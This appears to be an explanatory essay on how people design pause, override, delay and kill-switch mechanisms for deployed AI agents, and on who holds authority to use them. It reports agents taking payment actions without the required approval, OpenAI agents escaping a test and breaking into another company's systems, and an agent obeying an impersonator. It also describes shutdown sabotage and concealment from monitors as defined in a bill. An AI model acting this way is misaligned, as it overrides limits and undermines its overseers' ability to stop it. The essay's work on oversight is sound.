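# Designing human pause, override and delay mechanisms for deployed AI systems, and their effects on trust

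## What it means to pause, override or delay an AI system

Pause, override and delay mechanisms are devices and rules that let people halt, overrule or hold up an AI system already in use. Some are technical, such as a button that cuts the system's access to a bank account. Others are contract clauses or rules, such as a requirement that two managers agree before the system acts. Their main purpose is to limit damage when a system goes wrong. They also affect what people think of the system and the organisation that runs it, and a badly designed mechanism can harm people's opinion of both even when it works.

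An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to files, browsers and outside services, which lets them take actions that a chatbot would only describe. For example, a wholesaler of kitchen equipment might use an agent to process its incoming invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery note, and instructs the bank to pay. The organisation that made the agent is its developer, and the wholesaler, which uses it, is the deployer.

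The company is invented, but the design is plausible. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes a very similar agent, which is not allowed to release payments above a threshold on its own or to change supplier records. Such limits need firm enforcement. In *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking test tasks for agents, the agents had to obtain approval for a particular action and amount before acting. Google's Gemini carried out twelve actions without the required approval, Anthropic's Opus eleven and OpenAI's Sol eight. In one attempt, Gemini transferred $51,800 when the approval covered $43,650.

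### Halting the agent and holding a payment

In an override, a person replaces or cancels one particular output or action while the system keeps running. For example, if a clerk notices that an AI agent is about to pay a supplier twice for the same ovens, she can cancel the second payment while the agent carries on with the rest of the queue.

By noon she has found three more duplicates, and the finance manager halts all payments until the IT team finds the cause. A stop ends a system's operation, wholly or in part, until someone deliberately restarts it. The manager's stop is also a pause, because it is temporary and he intends to follow it with a restart or a final shutdown. If he had instead revoked the agent's bank credentials and gone back to paying by hand, with no plan to restart the agent, the stop would not have been a pause.

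The wholesaler also has rules that apply when nothing has gone wrong. If a supplier's bank details change, 48 hours must pass before the agent may pay into the new account. A fixed time of this sort is a waiting period, and it runs whether or not anyone objects. A suspensive veto starts with an objection: the purchasing manager may hold any payment for up to five working days, but she cannot block it for good. The term comes from constitutional law. Bulmer (2017), in *Presidential Veto Powers*, a guide for people who write constitutions, describes a veto that holds a bill in suspense for a set period, during which the legislature cannot overturn it. (In that literature "override" is what a legislature does to a veto, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning in AI.)

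The company needs to decide in advance whether a held payment goes out or lapses if nobody has made a decision by the end of the fifth day. This choice can matter as much as the length of the hold. If the payment goes out by default, the manager has a power to delay it, but if it lapses, the manager has something close to a power to block it.

An approval gate can hold one payment without stopping the whole agent. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a gate that works this way. When the agent requests a payment that needs approval, the software saves a snapshot of the request, including the amount and the risk assessment, sends it to the approver and suspends that one chain of work. If the approver agrees, the work resumes from the same point with nothing altered. If the approver refuses, they send back their reasons. Meanwhile, the agent continues with other invoices. Someone who says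 "it's on hold" could therefore mean one payment or the whole agent, and the consequences are very different.

Halting the whole agent can also leave its records incomplete. If the manager stops it partway through a batch of two hundred payments, the bank may already have eighty instructions that the ledger does not show, and the agent may make those payments again when it restarts. A safe state is a condition in which a halted system does no further harm and loses nothing essential. Here, that would mean finishing or cancelling the current payment and recording all those already sent. Getting that money back would still require a way to reverse the payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes the power to reverse an agent's actions under interruptibility, along with the powers to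 pause, redirect and stop it. It adds that the agent must be unable to tamper with any of these powers.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) draws the boundaries differently. It reserves "intervention" for temporary changes after which the AI takes over again, which excludes the emergency stop. In its simplest example, a driver halts a self-parking car until a group of small children has passed. In another, a person reviews a purchase order that an AI component has generated and changes the quantity before it goes out. By the definitions above, the driver pauses the AI and the purchaser overrides it.

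A shutdown right is the power, under a law, contract or internal rule, to have a system switched off. The wholesaler's contract might require the developer to shut the agent down within an hour of a request. Stopping a system takes both a working switch and someone with the authority to use it, which is part of why Perez treats stopping as a legal and institutional practice rather than a button.

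### Who has to wait

People use the word "delay" for three very different situations. A person may have to wait before acting, an objector may have to wait for an answer, or an objector may be able to make others wait.

A treasurer who wants to raise the agent's payment limit might have to wait two days before she can. The delay burdens the person who wants to act, and its effect on trust probably depends on how she understands it. If the rule applies to everyone and she spends the two days checking figures, she may see it as ordinary prudence, or even as a sign that the company is careful with the agent. If the rule appeared the week after she criticised the agent, she is more likely to think the company distrusts her.

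A supplier whose invoice the agent has rejected is in a weaker position. He complains and waits for an answer, and meanwhile the agent may go on rejecting his invoices. He doesn't know whether the complaints desk is investigating, short of staff, or ignoring him. His opinion of the complaints desk will probably suffer first, and his opinion of the agent may not change at all.

The purchasing manager's suspensive veto makes other people wait. Her objection takes effect immediately, so she may well be more satisfied with the whole arrangement. The people she delays may be less satisfied, for example a supplier who needs the money by Friday or a colleague who suspects her of pursuing a quarrel.

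A single five-day hold can affect several people in different ways. The manager imposes it, the supplier waits to hear why, and the treasurer wants to pay but can't. We can't say whether the delay raised or lowered trust without specifying whose trust, and in what.

Research on slow AI answers concerns the seconds between a question and the system's reply. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful. Many participants interpreted the longer waits as deliberation, though the waits sometimes caused frustration. In contrast, *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no evidence that extra waiting made users value answers more when they watched those answers appear, and long waits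 made them less likely to keep asking questions. The finding that people attach varying meanings to a wait may also apply to a three-week silence from a complaints desk, but the size of the effects surely does not, since the person waiting there has a grievance and something to lose.

### Trust, reliance and confidence in the channel

Trust is a belief that the system will perform well, while reliance is using it or following it. A clerk with four hundred invoices to clear by Friday may doubt the agent and still approve everything it proposes. An auditor may think the agent excellent and still check every tenth payment because his profession requires it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on chatbots and health information, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

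Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* The students trusted their teaching staff more than AI but turned to AI more, because they could ask it in private and at any hour. The sample is very small and the students reported their own habits, but the study shows how someone can rely on a system they do not trust.

A survey that asks the wholesaler's staff whether they trust the agent will therefore not show whether they would catch its duplicate payments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis argue that measurements of trust do not reveal whether people do this. More trust is also not always better. Herrmann notes that trusting a system more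 than its reliability warrants leads to costly errors, while trusting it too little leads to needless checking.

The mere existence of override powers can change what people expect. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that when an organisation adds a human overseer, both the deployer and the people affected may assume that the overseer will catch every anomaly. A cancel button on the clerk's screen could therefore raise trust in the agent without preventing any wrong payments.

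An official channel is the recognised route for an objection, such as an appeal, an internal report or a regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients of objections from staff at AI companies. Confidence in a channel is the belief that someone at the institution will hear an objection fairly and in time to matter. Timing is part of the definition because even a fair ruling can come too late to help, for example after a supplier has gone bankrupt.

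Staff can gain confidence in the process for reporting problems with an AI system while losing trust in the system itself. For example, if a finance manager pauses an AI agent within an hour of a clerk's report, staff may trust the agent less but have more confidence in the reporting process.

### Acting alone

Unilateral action means acting alone, outside the official channel, on a matter in which others have a say. A clerk who presses a stop button she is authorized to use is not acting unilaterally, and neither is an engineer who goes to a regulator, even if the employer objects. Calling an act unilateral does not imply that it is wrong, since some people who go around the rules turn out to have been right. Whether an act is unilateral depends on who is disagreeing, as the invoice agent example shows.

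| Who disagrees | Through the official channel | Unilaterally |
|---|---|---|
| A user, such as the clerk | Asks the finance manager to change the approval threshold | Splits a large invoice so that each half falls below the threshold |
| A member of staff at the developer or deployer | Files an internal report or contacts a regulator | Leaks test results, or disables the agent without authority |
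| An outside researcher | Reports a flaw to the developer and agrees a publication date | Publishes the flaw before that date |
| A company | Appeals against an order to pause the agent | Restarts the agent while the order stands |
| An official | Orders a pause under a legal procedure | Forces a pause outside any such procedure |

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers well-known whistleblowers from several industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of them made their first report to someone outside their organisation, and more than 80 per cent made their last report to an outside party. That party may have been a regulator, so these whistleblowers went outside their employer's channels but not necessarily outside all official ones.

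It can be just as hard to tell whether officials have acted unilaterally. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair statutory process. The government cited national-security authorities but has not published the order or stated its precise legal basis, so whether the order was unilateral is disputed. In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed a release at the government's request, under protest. That case is easier to classify because OpenAI disagreed but did not act unilaterally.

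### Two hypotheses about delay

One hypothesis is that delay gives people time to calm down and get more information. Bulmer gives the example of Ecuador, where the legislature cannot overturn a president's veto for a year, so that political passions can subside and more people can join the debate. Delay also lets legislators change their minds without losing face. At the wholesaler, a manager might be convinced on Friday evening that a supplier is a fraud and want to cut the agent off at once. By Monday, the bank has confirmed that the supplier's new account is genuine. Delay helps in this way only if the urge to act comes from passing emotion rather than settled judgement, and if useful information arrives in the meantime.

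The opposing hypothesis is that people take delay as a sign that objecting is futile, and then bypass the rules. For example, a clerk might report duplicate payments and hear nothing for three weeks, while the agent pays out more every day. She might then conclude that nobody will act and disable the agent herself. Bulmer draws another political parallel, in which checks that are too strong can paralyse a government and so invite coups, coercion or bribery. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Orly Lobel prefers employees to raise concerns internally first, but thinks it reasonable for them to go outside if the internal process does not respond.

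These are arguments more than findings. Bulmer explains why a constitution might include a delay but doesn't test whether delays cool tempers, and Lobel judges what employees may reasonably do without measuring what they do. Beri and Baker do have data, which complicates the second hypothesis. In their cases, doubt that a report would lead to action was a common deterrent to reporting at all, so people who think an objection is futile may keep quiet.

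The cooling and futility hypotheses can also both be true, but of different delays. Cooling fits best when a person must wait before acting, and futility when an objector is waiting for an answer. In the second case, the effect depends largely on whether the agent keeps running during the wait and whether anyone tells the objector what is happening. With a suspensive veto, it also matters what happens by default when the hold expires, since a hold that always ends in payment may come to look like a formality.

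If complaints about the agent fell by half after the wholesaler introduced a compulsory wait, staff might have calmed down, or they might have given up on complaining and started splitting invoices. Someone would have to check the invoices to find out, because complaints could fall in either case.

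## Deciding who may stop a system and on what evidence

A clerk who is allowed to halt the invoice agent has less reason to disable it without her manager's knowledge, but she could also hold up two hundred legitimate payments because she misread one invoice. Perez divides the choice into four questions: what people can technically stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts.

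An escalator is a simple case because anyone may press the red stop button, anyone can see a trapped passenger, and stopping is usually safe. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but they suggest that people need to know they are allowed to stop a system before they will do it.

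An abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause an explosion or a leak, so the law is more selective about who may order one. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge the authority to order one. A company could adopt the same rule for an AI agent that makes payments, entitling a clerk to demand a decision on whether to halt them and the finance manager to order the halt.

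Agents add a difficulty that refineries don't have, because several organisations each control a part of the system. For the invented wholesaler, the four questions might come out like this:

| Who | What they can halt | Source of their authority | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators (the clerk and the finance manager) | The payment queue | Company rules | Which payments look wrong, but often not why |
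| The deployer (the wholesaler) | The agent's access to the bank and the ledger | Control of its own accounts, and its contract | Losses and complaints in its own business |
| The developer | The model, for one customer or for all | Its terms of service | Test results and faults across many customers |
| A regulator | Nothing directly, but it can order others to act | Statute | What companies report and what it can inspect |
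| A court | Nothing directly, but it can order others to act | The law, once someone brings a case | What the parties put in evidence |
| Affected people (a supplier) | Nothing | None, beyond a right to complain or sue | The harm, often before anyone else |

The people who know that a system is failing rarely have the power to stop it. A supplier may be the first to discover that the agent is rejecting valid invoices, but he cannot halt it. The developer can withdraw the model from every customer, but that won't recall instructions the agent has already sent to the bank. Perez calls this mismatch the central problem with agents, and adds that whoever profits from the system may have no incentive to interrupt it.

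The system must also be able to recognise the person authorised to stop it. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

### What has stopped AI systems in practice

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms run by a non-profit. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, dating from 2003 onwards. He used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. For each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been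 stopped. Perez decided the cases where their answers differed and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops, usually by withdrawing their own product. Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016. Agencies and other executive bodies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, including a Brazilian court's halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff built into the system, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", accounted for only 32 stops, or 13 per cent.

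The models identified no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for a stop and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges let it continue, and no other body was responsible for suspending it.

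The pattern reverses for physical harms and for agents. Authority was what was missing in 92 per cent of the economic cases, 90 per cent of the societal ones and 83 per cent of the informational ones, but in only 20 per cent of the physical ones. For agents, which here include self-driving cars and patrolling robots, the figure was 14 per cent, based on 35 incidents. The technology was missing in 30 of those, which involved fifteen vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, so the result applies far more to self-driving cars than to anything like the invoice agent.

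The two models that coded the incidents agreed on 91 per cent of them about whether AI was central, on 80 per cent about what stopped the system and on 60 per cent about whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still low. Perez chose 24 hard incidents on which the models had agreed, rechecked them and changed the coding of five. He deposited his procedure for settling disagreements in a research archive, under embargo, before applying it to the whole set, but after both models had finished and he had reviewed a preview of 200 incidents.

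The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less reliable. It has no agreement figure because the study recorded it only after Perez had resolved each case. It also depends on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap because victims mainly lacked a legal remedy. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the lack of software that can reliably screen out such content would classify many of those cases as technical gaps.

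The database contains only reported incidents. If a clerk halts an agent before any money leaves, nobody is likely to report it, so the true share of stops is probably higher than 20 per cent. The coding rules also lower the measured share, because they don't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. This rule seems hard to apply consistently. A shopping mall that docked its security robots days after one hit a child counts as no stop, while Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a fatal crash counts as one. Still, there would have to be a great many errors for technical cutoffs to be the usual way of stopping harmful AI, and the main results hold when Perez restricts them to incidents on which both models agreed.

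### What the law provides

Legislators could supply the authority to stop a system, which is often missing, but few have so far. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Only the requirements in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to systems in operation.

The EU's AI Act puts most of the responsibility on companies. Its stopping duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and would probably not cover the wholesaler's invoice agent. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider, roughly the developer, must build the system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system and to suspend its use if the deployer has reason to think it may present a risk even when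 staff follow the instructions. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale.

"Reason to consider" is a low standard of evidence, but the deployer decides for itself whether the evidence meets it, and relies heavily on the provider's instructions.

Articles 79 to 82 deal with public authorities. Under Article 79, if a risky system breaches the Act, the authority must order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most, and must step in if the company fails to do so. Article 80 lets authorities examine systems that a provider has classed as not high-risk. Under Article 81, once the European Commission finds one country's measure against a non-compliant system justified, every member state must restrict that system. If a system complies with the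 Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 82 requires the authority to make the company remove the danger. None of these articles lets an official operate the stop button described in Article 14, and the closest power is a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system's use.

Affected people have less. They can complain to the authority, which has to take the complaint into account but need not act on it.

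The start dates for these duties are less settled than the duties themselves. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most of its high-risk rules, and Perez gives that date for Article 82. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A deployer should confirm which date applies to its system before relying on Article 14 or Article 26.

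No AI-specific law in the United States lets the government halt a running system, but the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would. The sponsor's draft of 13 July covers companies that offer an AI system to others, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. Each company would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

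The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
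- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Only the item on deaths and damage requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the Secretary could act before a disaster. The definition of loss of control is so wide that, read literally, it might cover an agent that began sending suppliers reminders nobody had asked for. The draft also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would have covered a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

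When there is credible evidence of a risk, the draft lists milder measures: slowing the system down, disabling one capability, suspending it, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must consider whether to require companies to have these measures and whether any of them could disrupt critical infrastructure, but need not adopt any. An emergency order must be proportionate. The company must carry it out, preserve the model and its operating records, and tell users as far as practicable. Officials then check that the company has complied.

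A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request counts as refused. The company may also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Civil penalties can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A company that corrects a trivial or technical breach within 30 days pays no penalty. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it could not afford to defy an order for long.

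Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, and it went to a House subcommittee. Congress had not passed it by early October, when Perez described it, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would allow regulations giving a minister power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if there is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale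 harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and take steps to arrange a debate.

Data centre operators would need equipment and secure communication lines to receive such an order, and would have to hold regular exercises. Failure to comply would be a crime. The High Court could cancel requirements or award compensation over enforcement action, such as closing premises, but the text doesn't mention this route for the original shutdown order. An operator who objected to the order itself would presumably have to seek ordinary judicial review.

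The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, which more than ten MPs from several parties supported, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The Commons had not considered the proposal by 3 June 2026, and Parliament printed a Lords version of the bill on 17 June. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* reports that by September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones was proposing shutdown powers in the Lords, which suggests that the Commons had not added any to the bill.

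The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. On that description, ministers were seeking powers to investigate incidents more than powers to stop systems.

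### How likely harm must be

These rules require very different amounts of evidence. A European deployer must act once it has reason to consider that there may be a risk, while an American official would first have to determine that an incident had already happened. Both standards could be sensible, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager sees signs that a fraudster has altered suppliers' bank details. Let p be the probability of serious loss if the agent keeps running. If he stops it and nothing was wrong, the company loses C in late-payment charges and staff time. If he leaves it running and the fraud is real, the company loses L. A stop is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of carrying on is pL. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

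(1 − p)C < pL, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

If C is $50,000 and L is $2 million, the threshold is 50,000 divided by 2,050,000, or about 2.4 per cent. The manager should therefore halt the agent even if he thinks there is a 97 per cent chance that nothing is wrong.

The formula assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If half the money has already gone, a stop can save only $1 million, and the threshold rises to about 4.8 per cent. The formula also leaves out the option of making a quick phone call first, which is often better than either stopping or carrying on if little money leaves during the call. Nobody knows p to a decimal place, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing that a manager who waits until fraud is more likely than not has set the threshold about twenty times too high.

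A low threshold means many false alarms. At 2.4 per cent, the manager would stop the agent needlessly about 40 times for every time he was right. That is worth it at $50,000 a time, but the cost of a needless stop depends on how long it lasts. If a halt costs $50,000 a day and nobody reviews the decision for twenty days, C becomes $1 million and the threshold rises to 33 per cent. Quick review therefore makes it reasonable to stop on weak evidence. A company that lets any clerk halt the agent needs someone on call who can review the evidence the same day and confirm or lift the halt.

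Reviewers also have to be forgiving of needless stops. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. A clerk who expects to be reprimanded for a needless stop, but not for missing a necessary one, will privately use a threshold for stopping much higher than 2.4 per cent.

The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. The wholesaler will count its own late fees but may leave out the losses of a supplier who goes bankrupt because the agent wrongly rejected his invoices. If it does, it will set L too low and stop the system too late. This is a reason to give an outside body the power to stop a system, and the reason is stronger when a developer's model serves millions of people.

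C is enormous when a state shuts down a model everywhere. If a needless stop would do as much harm as a missed one, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a law that waits for a definite incident looks more reasonable. Even so, regulators have made very costly stops on early evidence. In March 2019, as Perez recounts, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. In 2010, a US judge blocked the government's six-month suspension of all deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, because officials had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. A regulator that wants to halt a whole class of AI systems should expect to explain why the evidence against one applies to the rest.

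### Whether the state should hold the power

The best argument for letting governments stop AI systems is that companies have not provided for stopping their own models. Perez found that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain commitments to delay or withhold a model, but nothing about halting one already running. The arguments against giving governments this power concern how they would use it.

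One fear is that officials will use stop powers arbitrarily. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, cites the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The government and the company disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and there was no independent technical standard to settle the dispute and no doctrine for when such a stop is justified. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) similarly complain that proposals for new powers leave unclear who can order a stop, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names an official and lists measures, so the complaint applies mainly to when a stop is justified, because the draft defines loss of control loosely.

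Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, accepts in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published shortly before the June order, that government should be able to block or reverse a release, including his own company's. He would limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A qualified third party would test each model first. Perez would require each order to give reasons, name the activity it stops, set conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is needed. Anyone affected would get a prompt review. These limits would have answered much of the criticism of the June order, but they would slow officials in an emergency.

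Political favouritism is harder to guard against, because a government can apply a well-drafted rule only to companies it dislikes. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that when the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026, a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The case concerned government purchasing rather than a shutdown, but it shows that the risk is real and that courts can respond. Amodei asks for safeguards against favouritism. Outside testing would be one, because a minister could not easily halt a model that had passed while allowing one that had failed to keep running. The AI Kill Switch Act offers weak protection against favouritism, because the first appeal goes back to the official who gave the order and the system stays off while the company waits.

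A broad stop also hurts people unconnected to the danger. A data centre may run a hospital's records alongside a rogue agent, and closing the building would shut down both. According to Perez, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico after the drilling suspension, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Using the narrowest measure that works, such as suspending one account or moving users to an earlier version, would limit this harm. Sobel's amendment allows a minister to shut down a single AI system instead of the whole building, but doesn't require the minister to try that first.

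Some critics think the switch itself is dangerous. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a July opinion article in the Washington Examiner, takes that view of the American bill. An attacker could, for example, learn to imitate the official who gives the orders and turn off systems that hospitals or banks depend on. Perez accepts that every additional person with authority to stop a system is another person an attacker could impersonate. He would require the system to verify both who is giving the command and whether that person may give it, using equipment the agent can't alter.

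A national power to stop a system may also fail to reach it. TechRound points out that a capability may already have spread by the time a government orders a halt, and that an order to close a British data centre would not stop a model running in Virginia. Governments can respond by claiming authority over foreign companies, but this again raises the fear that they will use the power arbitrarily. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the October clause would give the British government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

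The need for speed is a reason to let whoever is closest to the system act first. Perez thinks courts and agencies are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act, and even the American bill requires the Secretary to consult two other officials before giving an order. A finance manager can cut off an agent's bank access in a minute, and his own company bears most of the consequences. A minister is better placed to act when the danger involves many deployers, or when the company that could stop the system refuses to.

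## Building a stop that works

Cutting off the invoice agent's bank access takes a minute, but it halts only the work that needs the bank. An agent consists of a model that produces text and ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions. When the model generates a request to pay a supplier, no money moves until the software that holds the bank credentials (passwords and digital keys) passes the request on. Perez points out that this software is a good place to impose a halt, because revoking a credential or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces.

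There is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains, because powerful AI systems run across many computers. Operators therefore need several measures, and each one leaves something running. At the invented wholesaler, they would work roughly as follows:

| Measure | What it halts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the system | Nothing, but fewer payments leave each hour | Every function, including the faulty one |
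| Disabling one capability, such as changing suppliers' bank details | That action | Reading, matching and paying invoices |
| Suspending an account | The agent's work under that account | Other accounts, and instructions already sent |
| Revoking credentials | Anything that needs those keys | The model, and any access through other keys |
| Stopping the model's output | All new decisions | Scheduled payments and scripts the agent has already started |
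| Returning to an earlier version | The faulty version | An older agent, with its older faults |
| Returning to a manual process | The agent | Instructions already sent, and a backlog for staff |

Slowing the agent gives people time to investigate, although it doesn't stop the agent. If the agent normally sends 60 payments an hour and the manager caps it at six, a fault that takes two hours to find affects 12 payments instead of 120. The cap causes little disruption, so it is a sensible response to weak evidence.

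Disabling one capability is appropriate when staff can locate the fault. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Anthropic built a permanent restriction into Claude Fable 5. According to Perez, filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Restricting a capability fails if the agent can get the same result another way. For example, an agent that can no longer change a supplier's bank details may still be able to email a clerk to ask for the change.

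Suspending an account and revoking credentials work best together. If the manager suspends the agent's account with the developer, its bank credentials may still be valid, and other software may be using them. Many services also keep open sessions alive after a password change, so he has to end those too. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch, a product that covers several of these steps. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, but customers would be wise to test that claim.

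Stopping the model's output goes further. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay to stored permissions, which the software checks each time a job requests more output and which can be a few seconds out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. The 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's public services use a separate arrangement.

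Returning to an earlier version keeps the service running. In July 2025, a faulty code change raised error rates in ChatGPT's search for about 35 minutes and in the gpt-4.1-mini API for about 20. Engineers quickly restored the earlier code, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Restoring an earlier version works only if the new version caused the problem and the old one is still compatible with the rest of the system.

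In August 2012, automated trading software at the firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that staff had installed new code on seven servers but missed an eighth, which ran an obsolete function. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then began making the same error.

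The wholesaler can return to paying by hand only if someone still knows how to do it and has the time. If it halved its accounts team after buying the agent, it may be able to stop the agent for an afternoon but not for a week.

### Safe states

A fast stop can do more damage than a slow one. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

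- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

An industrial robot carrying a car door can stop in three ways. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the arm may sag or drift before the brakes hold. A category 1 stop slows the arm along its path and then cuts power. A category 2 stop brings the arm to a standstill but keeps the motors powered to hold the door up. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again.

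Escalators show why a machine may need more than one kind of stop. The emergency button acts at once and can throw riders off their feet. Perez notes that for ordinary halts, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches.

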